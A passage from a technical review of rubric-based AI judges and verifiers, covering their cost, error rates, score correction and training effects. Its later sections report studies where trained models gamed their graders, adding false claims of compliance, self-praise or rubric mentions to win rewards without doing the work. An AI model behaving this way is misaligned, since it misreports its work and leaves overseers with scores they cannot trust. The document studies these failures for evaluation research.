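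Distillation is much cheaper. IF-CRITIC's data required 550,000 gradings by DeepSeek-R1, which would cost $5,500 at an assumed one cent each. Excluding the cost of the other models' checks and of training, a verifier like this would recoup that cost after replacing about 1.3 million Gemini verdicts, fewer than one run of the same size would need.

The table gives a starting point for common cases. In every row, the developer needs a few hundred human verdicts to test the judge, even if none are available for training. Those verdicts need to include enough criteria that were judged unmet.

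| Verdicts needed | Material | Human verdicts for training | Judge to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Any | None | The strongest general-purpose model available, one criterion per call | Small at this volume |
| Hundreds of thousands | Short texts, yes/no criteria | None | A decision model or the cheapest adequate language model | About $13 to $4,100 per million verdicts |
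| Millions | One kind of chat task, over several training runs | None | A small verifier distilled from a stronger model, with a check on every verdict | Teacher's gradings, training and hardware |
| Tens of millions | Criteria that depend on unwritten house rules | Tens of thousands | A verifier fine-tuned on human verdicts, tested on unseen prompts and a second team's labels | Human verdicts |
| Any | Medicine or other expert fields | None | The cheapest general-purpose model that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other | Experts' time for the test |
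| Any | Confidential data | None | An open general-purpose model on the developer's own machines | Hardware |
| Any | Long agent logs or office files | None | A strong general-purpose model that can open the files, since the trained verifiers above mostly graded chat responses | Reading the material |

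## From the accuracy of single verdicts to the reliability of scores

Developers rarely use verdicts one at a time. They repair responses that fail a criterion, count responses that pass every criterion, or average thousands of verdicts to compare two models. 90% accuracy on single criteria can be good enough for one of these uses and nearly useless for another. Even if every verdict is correct, the score is misleading when the rubric leaves out important criteria.

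### When responses meet most criteria

Suppose responses meet 90% of their criteria, and a judge correctly marks 90% of the met criteria and 90% of the unmet ones. Out of 1,000 criteria, 900 are met, and the judge wrongly rejects 90 of them. It also correctly rejects 90 of the 100 unmet criteria. Half of its 180 "not met" verdicts are therefore wrong, compared with 10 of its 820 "met" verdicts.

If *p* is the share of criteria that responses really meet, the share of "not met" verdicts that are wrong is

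*p*(1 − TPR) / [*p*(1 − TPR) + (1 − *p*)TNR],

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates. With both rates at 0.9, this gives:

| Criteria really met | "Not met" verdicts that are wrong | "Met" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

The judge is 90% accurate in every row, and only the responses improve. A developer who tested the judge on a weak model's responses could trust its verdicts that a criterion is unmet, but most such verdicts would be wrong when the judge grades a model that meets 95% of its criteria.

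Having a second judge recheck each "not met" verdict helps if the two judges make different mistakes. In the 90% row, an equally accurate judge with independent errors would confirm 81 of the 90 correct rejections and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so the share of rejections that are wrong would fall from 50% to 10%. Real judges share many errors, so the gain would be smaller.

Criteria with negative weights have the mirror-image problem, because serious faults are usually rare. If 5% of responses contain a fault and the judge is right 90% of the time whether or not the fault is present, 68% of its penalties go to responses without the fault.

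### Passing every criterion

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single wrong verdict can fail a response. If a rubric has eight criteria and the judge has an independent 10% chance of error on each, all eight verdicts are right with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. To get all eight right for 90% of responses, the judge would need to be 98.7% accurate on each criterion.

These errors mostly push the score down, even though the judge is as likely to pass an unmet criterion as to fail a met one. A response that meets all eight criteria passes only 43% of the time, because the judge has to recognise every one of them. A response that misses one criterion passes 4.8% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁷). If 60% of a model's responses meet all eight criteria and the other 40% miss one each, the measured pass rate is 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4 × 0.048, or 28%, compared with a true pass rate of 60%.

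Some published scores are higher than a judge like this could produce. GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the prompts in AdvancedIF, whose rubrics average 7.6 criteria. Even if every response met every criterion, a judge with independent errors would have to recognise about 97% of met criteria to pass that many responses. So either the judge rarely rejects a met criterion, or its errors are concentrated in a minority of responses.

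### Averages shrink the gap between models

Averaging is more forgiving, because opposite errors partly cancel. The judge's "met" verdicts come from criteria that the responses meet and the judge recognises, and from criteria that the responses miss but the judge accepts. The measured share of met criteria is therefore

*m* = *p* · TPR + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) = (1 − TNR) + *p*(TPR + TNR − 1).

Take a judge with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.80, and two models that really meet 70% and 75% of their criteria. Their measured scores are

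- 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.725;
- 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.7625.

The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.75 because it is multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.75 here. Statisticians call this factor *Youden's J*, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Qwen3.5-9B's balanced accuracy of 71.6% on RuVerBench's coding logs gives a *J* of about 0.43, which would shrink a 5-point gap to about 2 points. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/*J*² times as many responses, which is 1.8 times as many with the first judge and more than five times as many with Qwen3.5-9B.

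The direction of the error depends on the model's true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the measured score is too high when the true score is below (1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR) and too low when it is above. For the judge in the example, this crossover is 0.80. Both models' true scores are below it, so both measured scores are too high, and the weaker model's is inflated more.

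If the judge has the same error rates on both models and is better than guessing, shrinkage can't change their order. But the rates can differ, for instance because one model writes more tersely. Suppose that on the better model's responses, the judge passes 90% of met criteria and fails 85% of unmet ones, instead of 95% and 80%. That model now scores 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7125, below the weaker model's 0.725. Comparing the judge's balanced accuracy across models wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 87.5% on both.

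### How far apart judges can be

Pan and colleagues compared three judges on identical responses, and the results show how large these shifts can be. On criteria from CFBench, a benchmark of instructions with many constraints, GPT-4o gave a whole-rubric score of 80% and GPT-5.1 gave 55%. At least one of these scores must be off by at least 12.5 points, but the scores alone can't show which.

Even with the better settings, the judges were 12 points apart, so at least one was off by 6 points or more. That is larger than many of the differences that benchmarks report between models. A model's score from one judge is therefore not comparable with another model's score from a different judge.

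Language model judges were stricter than experts in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write research plans. For 100 research goals, three experts each graded the plans of the original and the trained model against ten criteria, and three frontier models graded the same plans. The judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most experts marked a criterion as unmet, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts marked it as met.

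The published agreement rates are enough to work out what score each grader gave each model. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Met criteria recognised, original | Met criteria recognised, trained | Score, original | Score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of experts | – | – | 78 | 84 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 22.1 | 29.3 | 18 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2 | 34.1 | 25 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 45.5 | 41 | 40 |

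GPT-5 Thinking's scores are about 60 points below the experts', but like them, it scores the trained model higher than the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are the closest to the experts', but it was the least able to detect the improvement. It scores the original model a fraction of a point higher because it recognised fewer of the criteria that the trained model met. Sampling error could easily explain a reversal this small.

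Much of this strictness comes from a different standard rather than careless reading. The judges checked each criterion against seven general guidelines, such as whether the relevant part of the plan overlooked a flaw or cost too much, and marked the criterion as met only if they found no violation. The experts, whom Goel and colleagues describe as lenient, usually accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it at all. Small models running on the researchers' own machines were also often too lenient until the prompt told them to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it. A true positive rate of 30% can therefore mean either that a judge reads badly or that nobody defined "met" before the grading started.

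### Correcting a score with a labelled sample

If the judge's error rates are known, a developer can reverse the formula for the measured score and estimate the true one:

*p* = (*m* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

For the first model in the earlier example, this gives (0.725 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. The developer estimates the two rates from a sample that both people and the judge have graded. The corrected score's margin of error has to include the uncertainty in those estimates.

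That uncertainty is often larger than developers might expect. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels give a 95% interval less than ten points wide, but the interval is that narrow partly because the corrected score is exactly zero and a score can't be negative. With the same judge, the interval for a model with a true score of 50% would be about 18 points wide.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares this correction with a method called PPI++. PPI++ starts with the average of the human labels and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's average score on the whole benchmark and its average score on the labelled sample. It uses the multiple that gives the most precise estimate, so the multiple is near zero when the judge adds no information.

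The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a model that really meets 70% of its criteria. It assumes 200 independent human labels, chosen at random from that model's responses, and a benchmark large enough that its sampling error is negligible.

| | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge (TPR 0.95, TNR 0.80) | ±6.4 | ±5.3 | ±4.1 |
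| Weak judge (TPR 0.75, TNR 0.68) | ±6.4 | ±14.3 | ±5.8 |

With the weak judge, the developer would do better to ignore the verdicts and report the 200 human labels than to use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Even with the good judge, 200 labels per model can't reliably separate models that are 5 points apart. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs about 430 labels per model to bring the margin of error on the difference down to 5 points.

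The Rogan–Gladen correction does have one advantage over PPI++, which generally needs fresh labels for each model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the labelled sample has a different share of met criteria from the benchmark, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both. If those rates are also the same across models, they can be estimated from one model's labelled responses and reused for every other model, which saves a lot of money.

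Fiedler tested that shortcut on answers to exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's, so sharing the rates was reasonable. In biology, its *J* was 0.18 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. Another judge, Mistral Large, showed a similar difference, so the gap is unlikely to be due only to a Gemma model grading its own family. In one of the biology comparisons, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

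The research plans show that correcting rubric scores with error rates measured on another model's responses can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose a developer had measured GPT-5 Thinking's error rates only on the trained model's plans and used them to correct both models' scores. The trained model's corrected score would be 84%, which matches the experts' figure, but the original model's would be 52%, although the experts' figure was 78%. The corrected scores would show an improvement of 32 points, compared with 8 points in the uncorrected scores and 6 points in the experts' figures.

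Fiedler recommends checking whether *J* differs between models before sharing the rates, but says this check is not enough on its own. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, for instance, *J* is 0.75 for both models, yet correcting with the weaker model's rates gives the better model 68% instead of 75% and leaves it in second place. Comparing the true positive and true negative rates separately is safer.

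The labelled sample also has to measure the judge's errors at the same level as the score. In the all-or-nothing example, the criterion-level rates of 0.9 can't correct the pass rate, because the judge's true positive rate on whole responses is 0.43. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that looks for failures by transaction agents, has the same mismatch. It measures the share of failure *patterns* that the judge catches, about 0.2, but the rate it corrects counts single turns of conversation, so it presents the result as a rough illustration. On one batch, the judge reported no failures. The formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, however many failures the judge missed, and only independent human labels can show the true rate.

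*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a more careful application, using GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made a similar point. It correctly classified 61 of 70 labelled similar pairs and 91 of 94 labelled dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and their margin of error allows for uncertainty in the rates. But a false positive rate based on three mistakes is a weak basis for this correction if similar pairs are rare. If only 3% of the pairs were similar, a classifier with these rates would label 5.7% as similar, and more than half of those verdicts would be wrong.

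### Errors that come in groups, and unequal weights

The calculations so far mostly assume that errors are independent, but some responses are harder to grade than others. Suppose a judge is 98% accurate on half of responses and 82% accurate on the other half. It is still 90% accurate overall, but it gets all eight verdicts right for 53% of responses instead of 43%. All-or-nothing scoring therefore works better when errors are concentrated in a few responses.

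Correlation between verdicts on the same response makes averages less precise, because each verdict adds less separate information. If that correlation is ρ and each rubric has *k* criteria, *N* verdicts are worth about *N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 500 responses, eight criteria each and a correlation of 0.3, 4,000 verdicts are worth about 1,290. An error bar that treats all 4,000 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of almost 1.8.

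The usual remedy is to resample whole responses rather than single verdicts when calculating the error bar. The study of AI reviewers similarly resampled its 82 papers, keeping all the pairs of comments on each paper together. Fiedler likewise resamples test questions together with both models' answers.

Resampling cannot reveal an error that the judge makes on every response. If a benchmark uses the same eight equally weighted criteria throughout and the judge always rejects one that responses always meet, every score is 12.5 points too low. Grading more responses makes the score look more precise without correcting this error.

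A criterion-level accuracy figure normally counts every verdict equally, even when the criteria have different weights in the score. In the hiking rubric, criteria 1 and 7 have a weight of 3 and the other five have a weight of 1, so a wrong verdict moves the score by 27 points on a heavy criterion and 9 on a light one. Suppose a judge errs on 30% of the heavy criteria and 2% of the light ones. It is wrong on 10% of verdicts, but those verdicts carry 17% of the weight. If it instead errs on 2% of the heavy criteria and 13.2% of the light ones, it is still wrong on 10% of verdicts, but they carry only 7% of the weight. Developers should therefore calculate accuracy with the same weights they use for the score.

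Liu and Wang's formula for ReVeR is an extreme case, because one mistake on a hard rule can outweigh perfect grades on every principle.

### Expert criteria against a model's own

All of this concerns how well the judge applies the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the rubric itself matters by keeping the judge and prompt the same and changing only the source of the criteria. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses with human preference labels. For each instruction, two experts independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most rubrics have four to six criteria. The table shows preference accuracy in percent.

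| Judge | No rubric | Rubric by the same model | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven judges tested were 22 to 28 points more accurate with expert rubrics than with rubrics the models wrote themselves. Neither better judges nor more generated rubrics closed the gap. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four generated rubrics per instruction and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash, however, reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen expert criteria, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it wrote itself.

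The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary responses, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that are easy to misjudge, such as those where the worse response is much longer or better formatted. This is why some judges without a rubric do worse than chance. But this selection did not obviously favour one kind of rubric, and a difference of more than 20 points is too large to dismiss. On these pairs, poor rubrics caused more wrong choices than judges' mistakes in applying good ones.

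One user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into MongoDB queries and "handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The expert rubric required the response to admit this and to say which cases it covers. The generated rubric instead required particular libraries and programming patterns. The judge using the generated rubric preferred a response that claimed to handle every case but didn't over one that handled a stated subset. Each verdict may have been right for its criterion, but the result was the opposite of what the experts wanted.

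The savings question from the earlier sections is also in this benchmark. The expert rubric requires the response to ask for the missing interest rate rather than guess it. ReVeR's rubric lets the response state an assumed rate instead. If the response that assumed 3% had got its arithmetic right, both responses would have met every hard rule in ReVeR's rubric.

The difference was largest on safety prompts. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 25.3% of them with a generated rubric and 91.3% with the expert one, because the generated rubrics often did not require a refusal.

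Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria directly with the experts'. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the expert criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched none of the experts'. The researchers call this second figure a hallucination rate, which is too harsh because several methods write about 15 criteria per instruction, while the experts usually wrote about five. A list of 15 that covered all five expert criteria, with one match for each, would still have two-thirds of its criteria unmatched. Some of the extra criteria may be reasonable, so the missing expert criteria are stronger evidence of a problem.

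Even with expert rubrics, the judges chose the wrong response in 15% to 27% of pairs. Some of these pairs may be ambiguous, but in others the judge assessed the criterion correctly and then chose the wrong response. For example, one rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response lacked it, but chose that response for its better explanation. Measuring accuracy on individual criteria would not reveal this error. Developers can avoid it by using a fixed formula to calculate the score from the verdicts instead of asking the judge for an overall decision.

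### No rubric is best at everything

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics that apply to many prompts, such as a company's general standards for a good answer. They compared rubrics from six methods, including their own, on four preference datasets. The table gives the judges' preference accuracy with each rubric, along with two other measures.

- *Agreement* is Krippendorff's alpha between three judges that use the same rubric.
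- The *fool rate* comes from a test in which one model writes responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. It is the percentage of attempts that get at least 7 out of 10 from the judge and that another model confirms as violations.

| Rubric | Agreement | Fool rate | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0 | 68.2 |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
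| PReMISE, as first written | 0.53 | 46.4 | 65.0 |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2 | 68.2 |
| PReMISE, selected by preference | 0.50 | 43.2 | 68.6 |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7 | 68.7 |

Judge agreement was almost as high with Inverse CAI's rubrics as with AgentEval's, but the attacks on Inverse CAI succeeded far more often. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and was the hardest to fool. Preference accuracy varied by less than four points and barely reflected these differences, so a developer who chose a rubric on that figure alone would overlook most of them.

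The fool rates are approximate, because in a validation sample people confirmed only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model reported. Auto-Rubric's good result is less useful than it looks, because on one dataset its criteria applied, on average, to only 3% of prompts.

A rubric can also measure fewer independent qualities than it has criteria. Roy and colleagues estimated the number of independent qualities from how strongly the scores on different criteria correlate. On one dataset, they estimated about 10 for Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria and about 15 for PReMISE's 20. When two criteria overlap, a response can lose points twice for a single fault or a single misreading by the judge.

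Roy and colleagues then tried to improve their rubric by keeping only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. This raised preference accuracy by 3.6 points, but agreement between judges fell slightly and the criteria applied to fewer prompts. On the dataset used for the overlap estimate, the number of independent qualities fell from 15 to 11. Rewriting criteria to close loopholes reduced the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% but barely changed agreement or preference accuracy.

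### Better rankings from worse rubrics

Liu and Wang found a similar trade-off in ReVeR's rubric generator. Training on preference rewards raised average preference accuracy by one point but made the rubrics less similar to the expert rubrics in RubricBench. They measured similarity by using a model to match each criterion against the expert rubrics. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Instruction following, before | Instruction following, after | Chat, before | Chat, after |
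|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert criteria recovered | 47.2 | 39.2 | 31.1 | 27.4 |
| Generated criteria that match an expert's | 48.3 | 39.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| F1 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Hard rules among the criteria | 66.1 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Preference accuracy on the same prompts | 61.0 | 62.1 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

A rubric received no reward when the two responses tied. This happens often with hard rules, which are graded yes or no, but rarely with principles, which are graded from 0 to 100, so the generator learned to write more principles and fewer hard rules. Ties fell from 4.1% to 1.4% of pairs on instruction following and from 3.5% to 0.9% on chat. But the judge is less accurate on pairs that the principles decide, which cancelled most of the benefit of fewer ties on these prompts.

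Many of the expert criteria that disappeared were explicit requirements, such as writing the whole response in Spanish, and many of the new principles were general qualities, such as accuracy. If both responses in a training pair are in Spanish, the generator loses no reward by leaving out the language requirement. A later response in English could then score high even if every verdict were correct.

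## What happens when a model is trained on the verdicts

A judge that is 94% accurate on a model's responses can drop to 50% after that model is trained on its verdicts, even though the judge hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning makes the responses that the judge accepts more common, including those it accepts by mistake. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the model's reward rises because it exploits the judge's errors rather than because its responses improve.

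Suppose a policy meets a criterion in 30% of its responses. The judge accepts 95% of those responses and 5% of ordinary failures, but it accepts 80% of failures that end by claiming success. The table shows what happens if training makes such claims common. All figures are made-up percentages.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion met | 30 | 30 |
| Not met, no claim | 69 | 10 |
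| Not met, with a claim | 1 | 60 |
| Responses the judge accepts | 33 | 77 |
| Judge's true negative rate | 94 | 31 |
| Judge's accuracy | 94 | 50 |

The policy's score more than doubles, although its responses meet the criterion no more often than before. A test on 200 responses from before training would include about two with a false claim, too few to reveal the verifier's weakness.

### Claims of compliance in AdvancedIF

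When He et al. first trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow instructions, the model began to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the verifier into giving high rewards. In response, they fine-tuned the verifier on human verdicts, which made it about as accurate as o3-mini, and added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires it to be complete, with a last sentence that isn't cut off.

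All-or-nothing scoring makes these criteria powerful, because a response that fails either one gets no reward. If the reward were the fraction of criteria met, failing one of ten would lower it by only a tenth of the maximum, and a response could gain more than that by making a persuasive false claim.

He et al. write that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence is qualitative. They published one example for each remedy and did not report how often the claims appeared.

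In the example for the fine-tuned verifier, a user asks for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the untuned judge writes the invitation, discusses its exclamation marks and then rewrites the whole text several times. The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier writes one clean invitation, but with ten exclamation marks instead of five.

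The other example is a request for number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the added criteria explains how its jokes meet the requirements and repeats the set several times, while the policy trained with them writes five jokes and nothing else.

The benchmark results are stronger evidence that the final policy improved. Its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 when judged by o3-mini, which had no part in the reward. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the instructions, its score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0.

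The reward rule also affected what the policy learned. The table breaks down the AdvancedIF scores from the first section by category and adds the policy's scores before training.

| | Single-turn instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
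| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The fraction-met reward raised the policy's average score but lowered its score on single-turn instructions by 11 points. The average reported for the mixed reward is probably a copying error, because it is inconsistent with the category scores and identical to the first one.

He et al. suggest that the all-or-nothing reward did best partly because the verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria, which add noise to a fractional reward. This is plausible, because a false "met" always raises a fractional reward but earns the all-or-nothing reward only if the verifier also accepts every other criterion. However, a response's general claim that it followed the instructions may sway all the verdicts at once, and the response then gets the full all-or-nothing reward.

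### How much of a score can be false

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such claims can inflate a score. They trained small Qwen models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. In one, the model imitated answers written by a larger teacher model that had seen the rubric. In the other, the model wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token.

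After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses and 1.7% of the second's as containing mentions of the rubric or assurances of their own quality. The same judge then regraded the flagged responses under an instruction not to give credit for claims alone. The first policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

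One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The first policy's response described a derivation and said that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. The judge gave it full marks. The second policy's response contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

The judge could evidently discount these claims when told to. Its original prompt asked for all the verdicts in one call without explanations, which was the least accurate setup in Pan and colleagues' tests. A better prompt might have prevented much of the damage.

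Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the claims came from the teacher, which was prompted to maximise the rubric score. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy instead learned to get credit for answer outlines that lacked the required content.

### A more accurate judge and a worse policy

Liu and Wang compared ReVeR with two pairwise judges, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, by using each to provide the reward when training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ReVeR's score can serve directly as the reward, but a pairwise judge needs another response to compare each response with.

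*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this for Rubric-ARM by having the policy write a reference response, always choosing the most likely next token. The policy then samples several other responses, and the judge compares each with the reference twice, once in each order. A response earns 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it wins neither.

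The table shows the policies' results after training. IFEval's strict score applies its checks to the response as written. The loose score also accepts responses that pass only after the first line, last line, or bold and italic marks are removed. On Arena-Hard, a language model compares responses side by side, and the style-controlled score adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The last column counts how many of the 541 IFEval responses end by explicitly claiming compliance.

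| Reward | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.1 | 74.5 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 1 |
| Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 78.6 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 75.4 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 56 |
| ReVeR, distilled | 76.0 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 2 |
| ReVeR, rubric generator trained further | 76.0 | 79.1 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 2 |

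The policy trained with Rubric-ARM gained nine points on Arena-Hard and lost nine on strict IFEval. Most of the Arena-Hard gain disappears after the style adjustment. The loose IFEval score is 12 points above the strict one, which means many of the failures come from text the policy put around its answers. For example, a closing sentence can push a response over its word limit or add capital letters to a text that should have none. On MulDimIF, another instruction-following benchmark, the policy failed 63% of the capitalisation requirements, compared with 4% for the starting model.

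Preference accuracy gave no warning. Rubric-ARM averages 66.3% on ordinary preference pairs and Rubric-RM 63.9%, yet the more accurate judge produced the worse policy.

Rubric-ARM and ReVeR differ in several ways that could explain this. ReVeR can run programs, scores responses separately, learned to write rubrics from the instruction alone and starts from a newer base model. Liu and Wang stress the programs, since a claim of compliance can't change a word count. That is true for mechanical criteria, but it can't be the whole explanation. Rubric-RM also compares pairs, has no programs and learned its rubrics from contrasting responses, yet its policy made only one claim and improved on strict IFEval. (It was not unharmed, because it failed 34% of MulDimIF's capitalisation requirements.)

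Unlike Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM was trained with reinforcement learning on preference labels. This may have taught its judge to favour features common in preferred responses, such as a confident summary, whether or not they are relevant to the criteria. The result could also be due to chance, because Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, and training can reinforce a trick only after the policy happens to produce it. Training a policy with ReVeR's judge but with Python switched off would test the role of programs more directly.

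The training method also mattered. Liu and Wang used Rubric-ARM for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which the policy learned from a fixed set of better and worse responses written by the starting model. Its strict IFEval score then rose to 73.9. The starting model almost never claims compliance, so the policy had few examples from which to learn the habit. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new responses, so if claiming compliance earns a high reward once, the policy can learn to do it more often.

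In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted such a flaw. One judge gave Qwen3-4B's responses a normal score, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Because they recorded the score and the bonus separately, they could see when the bonus grew while the normal score stalled or fell.

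Hacking began in six of the eight runs, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. On instruction-following prompts, it began at step 116 when the bonus was for particular words and at step 478 when the bonus was for self-praise. Hacking usually began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. A run that stops after 300 steps can therefore look safe even though the judge has a serious flaw.

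The self-praise run showed the same pattern as Rubric-ARM's policy. It scored lower than a policy trained without the bonus on a strict instruction-following test (23.7 against 33.3) but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). This makes it more likely that rewarding self-praise caused the similar pattern in Liu and Wang's experiment.

### Ordinary mistakes multiply too

A policy can exploit a judge without making any obvious claims. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but their grades did not affect the reward.

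Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three outside judges rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the outside judges on 83% of medical criteria, and the stronger one on 92%. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier kept most of its gain to the end.

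Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrong credits into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted content that was merely related to the criterion. These proportions hardly changed during training, so the policy mostly elicited more of the errors the verifier already made. Developers can therefore look for likely exploits in the verifier's ordinary errors, and splitting compound criteria before training should remove some of them.

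A stronger verifier doesn't help with qualities the rubric leaves out. On the medical questions, three outside judges compared the policy trained with the stronger verifier to the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the responses more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward including something, so adding material usually raised the score.

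The size of this reversal is uncertain. The prompt for judging without a rubric told the judges to count false claims and to mark down long lists with errors, which favours the untrained model's shorter responses. No human judges made this comparison.

### How good must a judge be before it becomes a reward?

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight general-purpose models as judges whose verdicts might be used to reward correct citation. They used 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source from one long report on 25 topics, and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. Each model made 1,248 decisions, judging for every pair whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six models proposed the gold labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

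Price didn't predict accuracy. GPT-5 mini, the third-cheapest of the eight judges, had the highest F1 for "met" on relevance, at 0.908. But 79.3% of the sources were relevant, so a judge that always answered "met" would score 0.885, and six of the judges scored lower than that. On factual support, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.750, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped.

For a reward, the kind of error matters more than F1. The published rates for two judges on factual support imply the following counts:

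| | GPT-5.4 mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for "met" | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims rejected, of 115 | 21 | 54 |
| Unsupported claims accepted, of 509 | 71 | 12 |
| "Met" verdicts that are wrong | 43% | 16% |

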